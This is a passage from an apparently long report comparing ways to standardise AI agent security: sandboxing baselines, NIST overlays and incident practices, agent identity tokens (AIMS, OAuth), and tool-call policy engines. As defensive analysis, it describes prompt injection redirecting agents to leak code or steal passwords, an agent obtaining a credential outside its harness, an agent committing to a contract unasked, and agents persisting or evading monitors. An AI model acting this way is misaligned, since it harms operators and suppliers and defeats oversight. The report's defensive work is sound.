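Staff at Docker, Keycard and Snyk drafted the baseline. Docker sells container and sandbox products that meet part of it, and Keycard and Snyk sell products for access control and security testing, so all three companies have a commercial interest in the list, though that doesn't make it wrong. The evidence column is the most useful part for a standard because it requires more than a written policy. To meet the last outcome, for example, Company A would have to show that it had tried revoking its agent's access and that this worked.

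Discovery is difficult because an agent may not appear as a separate program. Familusi and colleagues point out that a text file can be documentation in one directory and, in another, a skill that changes what the agent does. A user can also connect a new tool during a session without installing anything. Familusi and colleagues propose that business teams register and own their agents, while the security team decides which agents must be registered. A broker gives credentials only to registered agents, so teams have a reason to register them. The kernel-first baseline has no equivalent. It protects the sandboxes that A sets up, but not another agent that an employee runs on a laptop.

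The Constrain outcome covers combinations of permissions as well as individual ones. Familusi and colleagues use the existing term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents injected text from causing data theft. Company A's agent has all three because it reads package documentation written by strangers, works on private source code and opens tickets with B. An auditor who checked each permission separately might approve them all. A could split the task so that one agent edits the code and another, which never sees the code, writes the ticket from a short description that an engineer has approved.

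They would enforce the same policy on a laptop and in the cloud "even where the enforcement mechanics differ", which is the outcome position. Yet some of their advice is specific. Each task gets a disposable sandbox that can reach only the network destinations its profile approves, and neither the agent nor an ordinary user can weaken that profile. The agent may run code freely inside the sandbox, but its work must pass the same release checks as a person's before it leaves. Those checks matter when A chooses a profile, because if A lets the agent merge changes and the code host deploys every merged change automatically, the agent can alter the live service without holding a production credential.

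### How a control overlay works

Organisations can write outcomes down using an existing framework, the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. It contains more than a thousand controls and extensions to them, and US federal agencies already have to use it. The controls are meant for systems of every kind, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill. A control overlay is a reusable set of decisions about the catalogue for one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance on how to interpret the rest.

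Control AC-6, least privilege, allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An organisation might treat an employee's whole job as the assigned task and grant access for years. An overlay for agents could define a task as a single piece of work. It could also state that the harness and every program it starts count as processes acting for the user, and that none of them may change its own permissions. Company A would then give its agent access to one project until the repair was finished.

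SC-7(5), which extends the catalogue's boundary protection control, requires organisations to block network traffic by default and allow it by exception. It leaves a blank for where the rule applies, which an overlay could fill with "every sandbox in which an agent runs". The overlay's added guidance could require the check to run outside the sandbox and to cover indirect routes such as name lookups. A would list its three approved destinations as exceptions.

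These adaptations are illustrations, not NIST's wording, but they show that an overlay depends little on the platform. One company could meet them with OpenShell on Linux, and another with a microVM behind a firewall. An assessor who already knew the catalogue would examine both companies against the same text.

### The state of NIST's overlay project

In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper and a plan for developing overlays of this kind (NIST, 2025). It proposed overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. In January 2026, it issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, with comments due by 13 February.

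The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". After the change, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed uses, and the only overlay draft it offered was the predictive outline. Fourteen months after the concept paper, companies had no draft agent overlay to adopt or criticise.

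Industry supports the approach. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to NIST's request for information on agent security. The most common position was that NIST should add overlays and profiles for agents to its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than create a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the trade group USTelecom took this view. Their agreement is unsurprising, since companies that already follow those frameworks would save money this way. They could also still disagree about what the overlays and profiles should specify.

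### The October 2026 key practices

Federal agencies moved faster on a narrower problem. On 16 October 2026, after the summer's incidents at AI developers, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments for AI models.

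All ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the emphasis on models that are unreleased or run with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026) goes further in its own announcement and urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices. Company A's engineers review the work of a finished commercial agent, so the company is not part of the main audience, but the NSA's appeal covers it.

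Practice 1 contains the technical controls:

- Agents get only the access that their tasks require. Where possible, a strict list limits the destinations they can reach, and any traffic passes through a monitored gateway.
- Organisations use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, and keep communication between agents to the intended channels.
- They identify and restrict ways for an agent to persist or communicate without permission, especially by copying model weights or running a model unobserved.
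- They tell agents the scope and limits of the task.
- They write down how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the enforcement, and build a way to block or terminate an agent quickly.
- They design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Before relying on the controls, they test them with both people and AI systems.

The official guidance's assumption about misconfigurations is close to the threat model of ClawLess, which treats every agent as potentially hostile. But NIST, NSA and CISA leave the choice of mechanism open. An organisation could build the gateway and the access limits with any or none of the Linux tools in a kernel-first baseline.

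The agencies' definition of an incident covers fewer cases than the controls do. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and these actions compromise the operator's policies or security measures. The case in which Microsoft's agent obtained a credential without going through its harness could qualify. The agencies count prompt injection as an instruction, so if text in a stranger's package documentation directed A's agent to collect passwords, A would handle that as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Limits on access and network destinations help in both cases.

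### Whether the practices neglect affected third parties

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". However, some of the practices do take victims into account. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 to notify the government and practice 10 to share information publicly. Practice 2 also includes creating channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information.

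The objection is stronger when it is about rights. Because the practices are voluntary, supplier B cannot use them to make Company A disclose that its agent caused damage. B can report damage through A's channel only if it knows that the agent was A's, and it might not know this if the agent used a borrowed password or an unfamiliar address.

NIST has also not yet settled how responsibility is divided between organisations. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Those roles don't include B, which only received a request from someone else's agent.

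### When the same outcome means different protection

Two organisations can claim the same outcome but have very different protection. Suppose a standard requires that "the agent cannot read production passwords". Company A meets it with Landlock, which covers every program the agent starts. Another company, C, adds a rule to its agent's file tool. Li and colleagues found that such rules in deployed coding agents do not cover the shell. C may sincerely believe it complies, and supplier B would see the same statement from both companies.

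The published guidance leaves similar room for interpretation. The agencies link most items in practice 1 to outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older list of general security goals. They link disposable infrastructure, restrictions on persistence and the list of network destinations to the same goal, PR.IR-01, which is to protect networks and environments from unauthorised use. An organisation with only one of these controls could say it was addressing the goal. Monitoring raises the same problem. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. The agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone, but the phrase "monitor for unexpected activity" covers both monitoring by AI alone and monitoring that adds other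 checks.

Documents that favour outcomes also differ in what they require. Familusi and colleagues would block unapproved destinations for every sandboxed agent. NVIDIA lists blocking by default only for its Adversarial profile and asks for a "restricted network" in the Isolated one. The agencies want a strict list "where possible". A company could meet one document's requirements and fail another's with the same network settings.

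More careful wording removes part of the difficulty. If the standard said that no process started by the agent can read the passwords, C's rule would clearly fail. Supporters of outcomes can also pair each profile with tests. A tester could put a harmless marked file outside the project and try to read it with the file tool, the shell and a short script. A would pass, and C would fail as soon as the shell printed the file. The test would not need to mention Landlock, so it would still work if A changed its mechanism.

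Tests of this kind cannot measure how strong a barrier is. A container and a microVM would both block access to the marked file, but only the container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel is more likely to let an attacker out of the container. For the Production and Adversarial profiles, a standard would therefore have to name acceptable kinds of isolation as well as outcomes. NVIDIA's "strongest isolation" is too vague for an assessor to apply. The Pod Security Standards for Kubernetes already attach specific settings to named levels of restriction. A standard for agents that did the same would give up some of the freedom that outcomes were meant to preserve, though mainly where failure would do the most harm.

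A tested profile describes only the sandbox that the tester examined. Even if A holds a certificate for the Connected profile, B can't tell whether a particular ticket came from an agent in that sandbox, another of A's agents or someone using A's name.

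## The case for starting with agent identity and delegated authority

Engineers who would standardise identity first argue that organisations whose agents deal with each other need a shared way to establish who is calling and on whose authority, whatever each does inside its own systems. When company A's agent opens a ticket with supplier B, the kernel's restrictions apply only on A's machine, but the request can include an identity credential.

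Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make a detailed proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, they believe that engineers must solve identity before they can reason about authorisation, or what an agent may do. For example, B must be able to tell A's coding agent apart from everything else A runs before it can let that agent open tickets but not close them. This argument concerns the order of work within access control, so it does not show that A should issue credentials before it builds a sandbox.

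IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." It says the necessary standards already work at very large scale, and that new proposals for agent identity keep reinventing them. The draft's six editors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity products and would benefit if agents used the same standards. Few organisations seem to have finished putting the standards together, though. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

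### A name and a credential that expires

SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads, which are running pieces of software such as servers or agents. A's coding agent might be named `spiffe://company-a.example/coding-agent`. Here `company-a.example` is the trust domain, and A assigns all the names within it.

The name alone proves nothing, because any program can send it. A's issuing service therefore gives the agent a credential, a signed document linking the name to a public key. The agent's software holds the matching private key. If B has A's verification keys, it can check the credential's signature and then require the caller to sign something with the private key.

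The credential may be a certificate, like those websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields. It expires quickly, perhaps within an hour, so a thief can use a stolen one only briefly. Software renews it automatically.

The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing a more general version of this model, but its documents are not finished. IETF's *WIMSE Welcome and Chair Updates*, slides from July 2026, lists the credential format as in last call, a final round of comments. At that month's IETF meeting, an editor described the remaining feedback as details and aimed to finish by November.

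### Access tokens and proof of possession

OAuth supplies the permission that goes with the identity. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that people already use OAuth when they let an application read their calendar without giving it their password. An authorisation server evaluates the application's request, often asks the user to approve it, and issues an access token. The application then presents the token to the service that holds the data. An agent's token names the agent in the `client_id` field and the user it acts for in the `sub` (subject) field.

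Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that organisations often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Static API keys are worse because they typically last a long time and give broad access.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without the private key. In the WIMSE version, the agent creates a second token for each message and signs it with that key. It contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the agent's identity token. B can refuse a copy that has expired, was meant for another service or repeats a number. OAuth has a similar mechanism, DPoP.

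Two machines can also prove their identities by exchanging certificates when they open an encrypted connection. But company traffic often passes through a proxy that ends one connection and opens another, so B would see the proxy's certificate. A signed message survives the proxy, though the signature protects only the parts it covers. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the request target usually contains just the path and query. B could not tell from a signature over that part alone whether the agent had asked to read a ticket or delete it.

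Proof of possession shows only that the caller can use the key. If another program on A's machine can use the key, its requests will look valid to B. Identifying the agent therefore depends on some isolation at A's end, which kernel-level controls can provide.

### Token exchange and transaction tokens

An agent that acts for an engineer often needs a different token for each service. With token exchange, a program sends a token it already holds to an authorisation server and receives another, for a different recipient or with less authority. The new token can name only the engineer, and then the receiving service can't detect that an agent is involved. It can also name the agent in an `act` (for "actor") field, which is the useful form for delegation between companies.

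Transaction tokens protect a request after it arrives. B's support system may consist of many small services, such as one that checks A's contract and another that stores attachments. If they all pass A's access token along, an attacker who finds it in one service's log can start a new request. B's system can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, which carries the caller's identity, the details of this ticket and a unique transaction number. The internal services accept the transaction token for this ticket only, and it doesn't work as an access token. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of a payment, where an attacker who stole the token could not use it to increase the amount.

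### The AIMS draft, layer by layer

Kasselman and colleagues combine these parts in a model they call the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The WIMSE working group has since adopted their draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group will work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. The July 2026 version, the last before adoption, arranges the model in layers, each relying on those below it.

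| Layer, from the bottom | What the July draft asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one unique identifier for each agent | Whether every running copy counts as a separate agent |
| Credentials | A cryptographic link to the identifier and an expiry time | The format, the lifetime and whether hardware protects the key |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal, after a check on the agent and its surroundings | What the check examines and what evidence it needs |
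| Authentication | Certificates on the connection or signed messages, with precautions against replay | Which method to use |
| Authorisation | Access decisions that take account of both the agent and its user | How to turn a task into a list of permissions |
| Monitoring | Tamper-evident records and prompt action on notices of revocation | Whether a service signs up for such notices |
| Policy | Rules that have versions and that people can review | The content and format of the rules |
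| Compliance | A comparison of the records with the policy | The criteria for passing |

One of the draft's firmest requirements is that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because injected text could cause it to disclose them. The harness also must not treat a click on "allow" in its own window as authorisation. The click must lead to a grant from the authorisation server, which makes the final decision. A company that runs its agents on static API keys would not meet the requirements either, because the draft describes such keys as an antipattern.

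The upper layers are much looser. Kasselman and colleagues advise against standardising the policy format in this specification because policies depend on local risks and laws. Company A could follow every rule in the draft and still give its agent permission to delete all of B's tickets, if B's policy allowed it. B could use AIMS to identify the agent that deleted them, but a rule that no coding agent should have that permission would have to come from a profile or baseline used alongside AIMS.

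### Following a ticket from Company A to supplier B

Suppose that A and B both adopt the draft, and that A's engineer asks the coding agent to report the fault in B's component.

1. A starts the agent. A's issuing service checks the software and its surroundings, then issues a credential. B learns nothing at this stage.
2. The engineer signs in to A's authorisation server with a passkey and approves the request to open tickets with B. The agent proves its own identity separately. A's server issues a token that names both of them, which B has not yet seen.
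3. The agent exchanges this token for a signed grant addressed to B's authorisation server. B's server checks A's signature, applies B's own rules and issues an access token for the ticket service. B now knows that A vouches for this agent and says that it is acting for this engineer. It does not know what the engineer typed or how A configured the sandbox.
4. The agent sends the ticket with a proof of possession. B learns that the sender can use the right key. It can't tell whether the text of the ticket reflects the engineer's wishes or an instruction in a package's documentation.
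5. The coding agent asks a second agent of A's to reproduce the fault and add the results to the ticket. The test agent has its own name and key. It exchanges the token it received from the coding agent for a grant to B, and B's server issues a narrower access token.

The main fields of that last token might look like this, in simplified form:

```json
{
  "iss": "supplier-b-authorisation",
  "aud": "supplier-b-tickets",
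  "sub": "engineer-7f3a",
  "client_id": "spiffe://company-a.example/test-agent",
  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "ticket", "identifier": "4812", "actions": ["comment"]}
  ],
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company-a.example/test-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "spiffe://company-a.example/coding-agent"}
  },
  "cnf": {"jkt": "hash-of-the-test-agent's-public-key"},
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The token permits the test agent only to comment on ticket 4812. The outer `act` field names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent that called it. The `cnf` field ties the token to the test agent's key, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970.

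B still depends on A for much of this. It relies on A's server for the information that the coding agent called the test agent, and it has no record of what the coding agent sent. If the coding agent had shared its own token and key with the test agent, B would have seen only one agent. But B does control the permissions, because its server can refuse to issue anything broader than "comment", even if A's server requests more.

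### How B comes to trust A's server

Step 3 works only if B already trusts A's authorisation server. Two companies with a contract can arrange this manually, but a supplier with thousands of customers would struggle to approve every agent its customers create. Cross-domain authentication was among the main subjects of an earlier meeting, attended by about 40 people on site and 60 online, according to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*.

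*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic that builds on AIMS, proposes that B trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns and signs a grant in that agent's name. Once B has set up trust in the customer's issuer on that platform, it can accept agents it has not seen before. A later version (Campbell, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) clarifies that B's policy still determines what each agent may do. That version covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so the engineer in the example would need a further mechanism.

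NIST, the US standards institute, has begun with the easier problem of identifying and authorising agents within an enterprise. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked companies how they might identify agents, which details about an agent are essential and how agents differ from other software. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a November talk. The project is considering OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, among other standards. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may include them.

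That exclusion makes NIST's project weaker support for the identity-first position. Within an enterprise, one department can issue all the credentials and settle disputes. A common standard matters most when B receives a request from a company it can't instruct. A's agent might count as trusted because A has a contract with B, but an agent from an unknown customer would not.

NIST has continued with a series of posts. The August post covers bad habits such as shared passwords and permanent keys. October's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026) covers design principles, and its title uses the same term as the IETF draft.

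Industry groups stress different weaknesses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains several identity standards, told NIST in March that users and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing in their use and deployment. If most companies have deployed only the simpler parts of widely used standards, those standards may help less than the "assembly gap" implies.

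The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) would tie an agent's identity to signed claims about its current code and model, and check both whenever the agent performs a critical operation. Under AIMS, these details are optional. The difference would matter to B if A replaced the model behind its coding agent, because the agent's name could stay the same while its behaviour changed. Whether B could trust A's claim about the model would depend on attestation.

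### Subagents and long chains

Engineers have not fully settled what an agent identifier refers to, as the IETF's November 2026 meeting, IETF 127, showed. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups about the identifiers that OAuth gives to client software. People have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from a particular running copy of it, which was tolerable for a calendar application. A coding agent, however, may create five subagents for a few minutes each. If they all share one identifier, B can't block only the one that misbehaves, but if each has its own, B may have to keep records on thousands of agents that no longer exist.

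The July AIMS draft has one field for the agent and another for the user or system behind it, but a request may have passed through four agents. OAuth's token exchange standard can record them all by nesting one `act` field inside another, as in the example. However, it requires the recipient to treat the earlier actors as information only and to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields. B could see that a chain had begun with an agent it distrusts, but would have no standard way to use that in its access decision.

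The delegation record can also have gaps. Sweeney (2026) asked the WIMSE mailing list how a chain of delegations should work when one step uses a browser cookie or an API key. Such a step carries no standard record of who delegated what, so every later service has to guess or trust the one before it. PEDIGREE, a separate proposal on the group's July agenda, would record delegation at every step.

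Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on tracing agents across services and organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but a session on AUDIT took place at IETF 127. A related IETF draft outlines audit records for uses such as payments and long-running agents. No standard for this exists yet, and the OAuth group is still reconsidering old assumptions. It held a series of meetings on them in September and planned more for October, but Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard.

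### Revoking an agent's authority

Suppose A discovers at 10:00 that injected text has redirected its coding agent. A can immediately stop renewing the agent's credential and refuse it new grants. But B's server issued the access token that the ticket service accepts. If that token lasts until 10:10 and the service checks it without contacting any server, the agent can keep using it for ten minutes after A acts, long enough to send 600 more requests at one a second.

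A and B could shorten this gap with the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one organisation tell another that it has withdrawn access or that a risk has changed. Kasselman and colleagues require anyone who receives such a notice to enforce it "without undue delay" and to stop using tokens that are no longer valid. But subscribing is optional, so B could conform to the draft, never subscribe and go on accepting the token until it expired.

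Alternatively, B's ticket service could check the token with B's authorisation server on every request. This delays each request and works only if A has notified B's server. Very short token lifetimes remain the most dependable protection between companies because they work without any message from A. However, they also cause A's agents to stop working soon after A's issuing service fails.

### Agents that use a person's own account

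All of this assumes that the agent has its own identity, which many agents lack. NIST describes developers who run agents locally under the developers' own accounts, which lets the agent impersonate them and use everything they can. If A's engineer does this while signed in to B's support website, A may later struggle to tell whether the engineer or the agent opened a ticket, and central records will not list the agent.

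B could require agent credentials on its API, but an agent that controls a browser can use the same web pages as a person. The problem is harder with consumers, because no employer manages their agents. FIDO, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on authenticators that would connect agents to their users' identities, but NIST considers this work early-stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. An identity standard would therefore not cover agents whose users ignore it, and B can't assume that a request without an agent credential came from a human.

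### What identity reveals about people

Giving B more information can reduce privacy for A and its engineers. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services can link an agent's requests to one another and to its user, they can learn what the user wanted as well as what the user did. Flanagan also asks whether a service always needs the agent's identity. A disputed purchase may require a record of who authorised it, but a service can often check that a request has valid authority without knowing the person behind it.

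AIMS has privacy and auditing goals that are in tension. It requires organisations to keep users' identities from unrelated services and recommends tokens that reveal little. It also calls for records that let an auditor follow a task across companies, which requires stable identifiers for people, agents and services. In the example token, A hides the engineer's name behind `engineer-7f3a`. A could use a different pseudonym with the code host and keep the list that connects them. The two outside companies could then not match the engineer's activity by pseudonym, though the agent's own identifier might still let them do so. However, B would need A's help to find out who was responsible for a damaging ticket.

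### A valid credential behind a harmful request

Critics object that a correctly identified agent can misuse authority it legitimately holds. Suppose a package's documentation contains an instruction for A's coding agent to include private source code in its next ticket to B. The agent would pass every identity check, because its name is genuine, its token has not expired, the engineer approved opening tickets and the proof of possession is valid, but the code would still leave A.

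Supporters reply that the grant should be so narrow and brief that misuse does little harm. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests format can already express "comment on ticket 4812", where older tokens could express only "use the ticket system". With such a grant, the redirected agent can't delete B's tickets, reach another supplier or return the next day. This reply is strong for actions that a permission can describe. NIST cautions that even under strict limits, an agent may find a forgotten credential or exploit a flaw to gain more access. This matches Microsoft's experience with its own production agent.

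The reply also holds only if someone chose the narrow permission correctly. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn an engineer's request into specific permissions, but leave the method out of scope. If the model does the planning, text it has already read may influence which permissions it requests. A person could approve each grant, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them by reflex.

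Even a perfect grant would not stop the leak, because the engineer authorised opening a ticket. The source code is in the ticket's text, which the access token does not describe. To catch the leak, A would need to examine the proposed action and its contents before the request left.

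## The case for putting the main controls at the tool call

Kernel controls would not catch the leaked source code in A's ticket either, because they let the agent read the project and reach B's support system. Advocates of control at the tool call argue that a standard built on kernel controls would miss any harm an agent causes using only permitted steps. They would put the main check between the model's proposed action and the tool that carries it out.

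Suppose Company A's agent may read a customer's record to reproduce a fault and may write to supplier B's ticket system, but must not copy details from the record into a ticket. The history-based rule in ClawLess could prevent the copying only by closing the connection to B once the agent had read the record, which would also block tickets that mentioned no customer.

### The gap between system calls and meaning

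When the model proposes a ticket, the harness receives a call such as `open_ticket(supplier="B", description="...")`. The kernel later receives requests to open a connection and send bytes, which the program has usually already encrypted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a web browser. The kernel controls which directories the browser may write to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website, a finer decision that depends on context. An agent turns a broad instruction directly into low-level actions, with no intermediate layer to apply the finer rules.

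The tool call captures only part of an action's meaning. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that tool descriptions are in natural language and do not declare side effects. An agent told to "clean up old records" might call a deletion tool with a wildcard and remove far more than the user wanted. The paper proposes that the platform classify calls as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for them) or irreversible, and require higher authorisation for irreversible ones.

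*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for such checks. Errico, an independent researcher, describes an agent that queries a customer table and then emails the results to a partner company. The user is allowed to do both, but together they amount to a breach. AARM therefore sorts actions into four classes. The first is always forbidden, such as deleting a production database. The second is normally allowed but blocked when it doesn't fit the session, like the email. The third is normally blocked but allowed when it does fit, like deleting records after the user asked for test data to be removed. The fourth covers actions whose context is too unclear to decide, which the system holds until it has more information.

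### OpenAI on credentials and authority

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security chiefs, explains why a valid credential does not necessarily make an action authorised. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company may permit payments of this amount to this vendor, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

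In another example, closer to Company A's situation, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. Approval limits what the agent sends, but it cannot change the fact that the agent has read a sensitive record, or stop it from disclosing the contents by another permitted route. Company A should therefore also control what the agent reads, for instance by removing names and addresses from records before the agent sees them.

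OpenAI sells agents to businesses and benefits if security teams feel able to deploy them. The guide recommends checks at the affected system and around the agent's runtime as well as at the tool call, which it does not treat as the main control. It says that "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe."

### How a policy engine decides on a call

To judge A's ticket properly, a policy engine like the one in Microsoft's toolkit would need five kinds of information:

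| Information | In A's case |
|---|---|
| The request | Open a ticket |
| The identity behind it | A's coding agent, acting for a particular engineer |
| The arguments | Supplier B and the text of the ticket |
| The history of the session | The agent has read a customer's record |
| The origin of the data | Whether the text came from the test log, the customer's record or a package's documentation |

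A could write its rule like this:

```
when an agent calls open_ticket(supplier, description):

    if the caller is not A's coding agent,
    or its grant does not cover tickets with this supplier:
        deny

    if description carries the label "customer data":
        deny, and reply "Remove the customer's details"

    if the session has read a customer record,
    and the origin of description is unknown:
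        hold until an engineer approves the text

    otherwise:
        allow, and record the decision
```

The check on unknown origin will apply often, because once the model has read the record, nothing in its output marks which words came from the record. Errico acknowledges that a model may summarise or paraphrase data before sending it, which makes its origin hard to trace. A cautious engine would then ask an engineer about every ticket in such a session, which risks consent fatigue.

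The rule also covers only one tool. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists. They call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. Under default deny, A's agent could not use a tool unless A had written a rule for it. They suggest two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Cedar comes from AWS, so the company has an interest in this choice.

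### Sapien's policies for sequences of calls

Fixed rules are hard to write for a general-purpose assistant because whether an action is appropriate depends on the task. For example, the assistant should send money when the user asks it to issue a refund, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The model receives no web pages, emails or other outside material at this stage, so an attacker can't use them to influence the policy.

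The policy describes permitted sequences of calls and can refer to earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must read the invoices before it pays, the payee must be Acme, and the amount must match the data it read. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, the policy at first allows only fetching that page. Sapien generates the rest of the policy after the fetch, so anyone who can edit the page can influence what the agent may do.

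Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and Toolathlon has 108 longer ones involving 32 applications. For the security test, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every check that used a language model on outside data. They then checked whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

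| Result | AgentDojo, four models | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 949 | 212 |
| Blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Blocked by a list of allowed tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Effect on completed tasks | 1–5 fewer of 97 | Within 4% of the rate without a policy |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 seconds | 679 seconds |
| Average time per task without a policy | 12–62 seconds | 548 seconds |

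Writing the policy causes most of the delay, which affects short tasks most. Blocked calls were rare on AgentDojo, but 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. Sometimes the policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of text, usually the contents of a file or message. A's ticket would be vulnerable in the same way. A Sapien policy could check the description for names and account numbers from the customer's record, but it would not reliably catch a paraphrase that still identified the customer.

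All four authors are affiliated with Google and built the prototype for Google's agent development kit. Their results also apply less well to coding agents, because they barred every agent in the Toolathlon test from running arbitrary Python and required Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands. They acknowledge that rules on a tool's arguments cannot check a whole program before it runs.

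### Tracking the origin of data

AgentKernel addresses the unknown-origin problem by labelling data when it arrives. Each label records whether the source is trusted and whether the content is secret. In A's session, the test log might be trusted and public, the customer's record trusted and secret, and a package's documentation untrusted and public. The simplest approach gives the whole session the worst label on each scale, so everything becomes untrusted and secret, and the agent can no longer write to B.

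Zou and colleagues instead label each item that the agent stores in memory. The system identifies which source passages support an item and looks for the least restrictive label that still fits. A note that "version 2.3 fails on empty dates" could keep the label of the test log, and A could let the agent use it in a ticket. The method depends on dividing the conversation correctly by source, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs those divisions and gives an item too lenient a label. They report no measurements of AgentKernel's speed, effect on task completion or resistance to attack.

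Other tracking systems do have test results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which uses a type system to control where information can flow. On AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, it blocked every injection except one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the policy was meant to let the agent show public reviews to the user. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier defence that has to separate planning from execution.

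Task completion falls most when the task itself requires acting on untrusted material. *RTBAS* (2025) tested two ways of detecting which data had influenced a call, one using a language model as judge and the other using the model's attention patterns. Without any attack, agents completed only 22 per cent of the Slack tasks with the first method and 33 per cent with the second, less than half the average across the benchmark. Many of these tasks involved reading an untrusted website and posting a summary. The models of early 2025 were weaker than today's, but a better model does not remove the conflict between the rule and the task. A's agent has to read package documentation written by strangers and use it in a repair, so a rule against acting on untrusted data would block its ordinary work.

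### Signed requests in Authenticated Workflows

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, attach a policy and a signature to every call:

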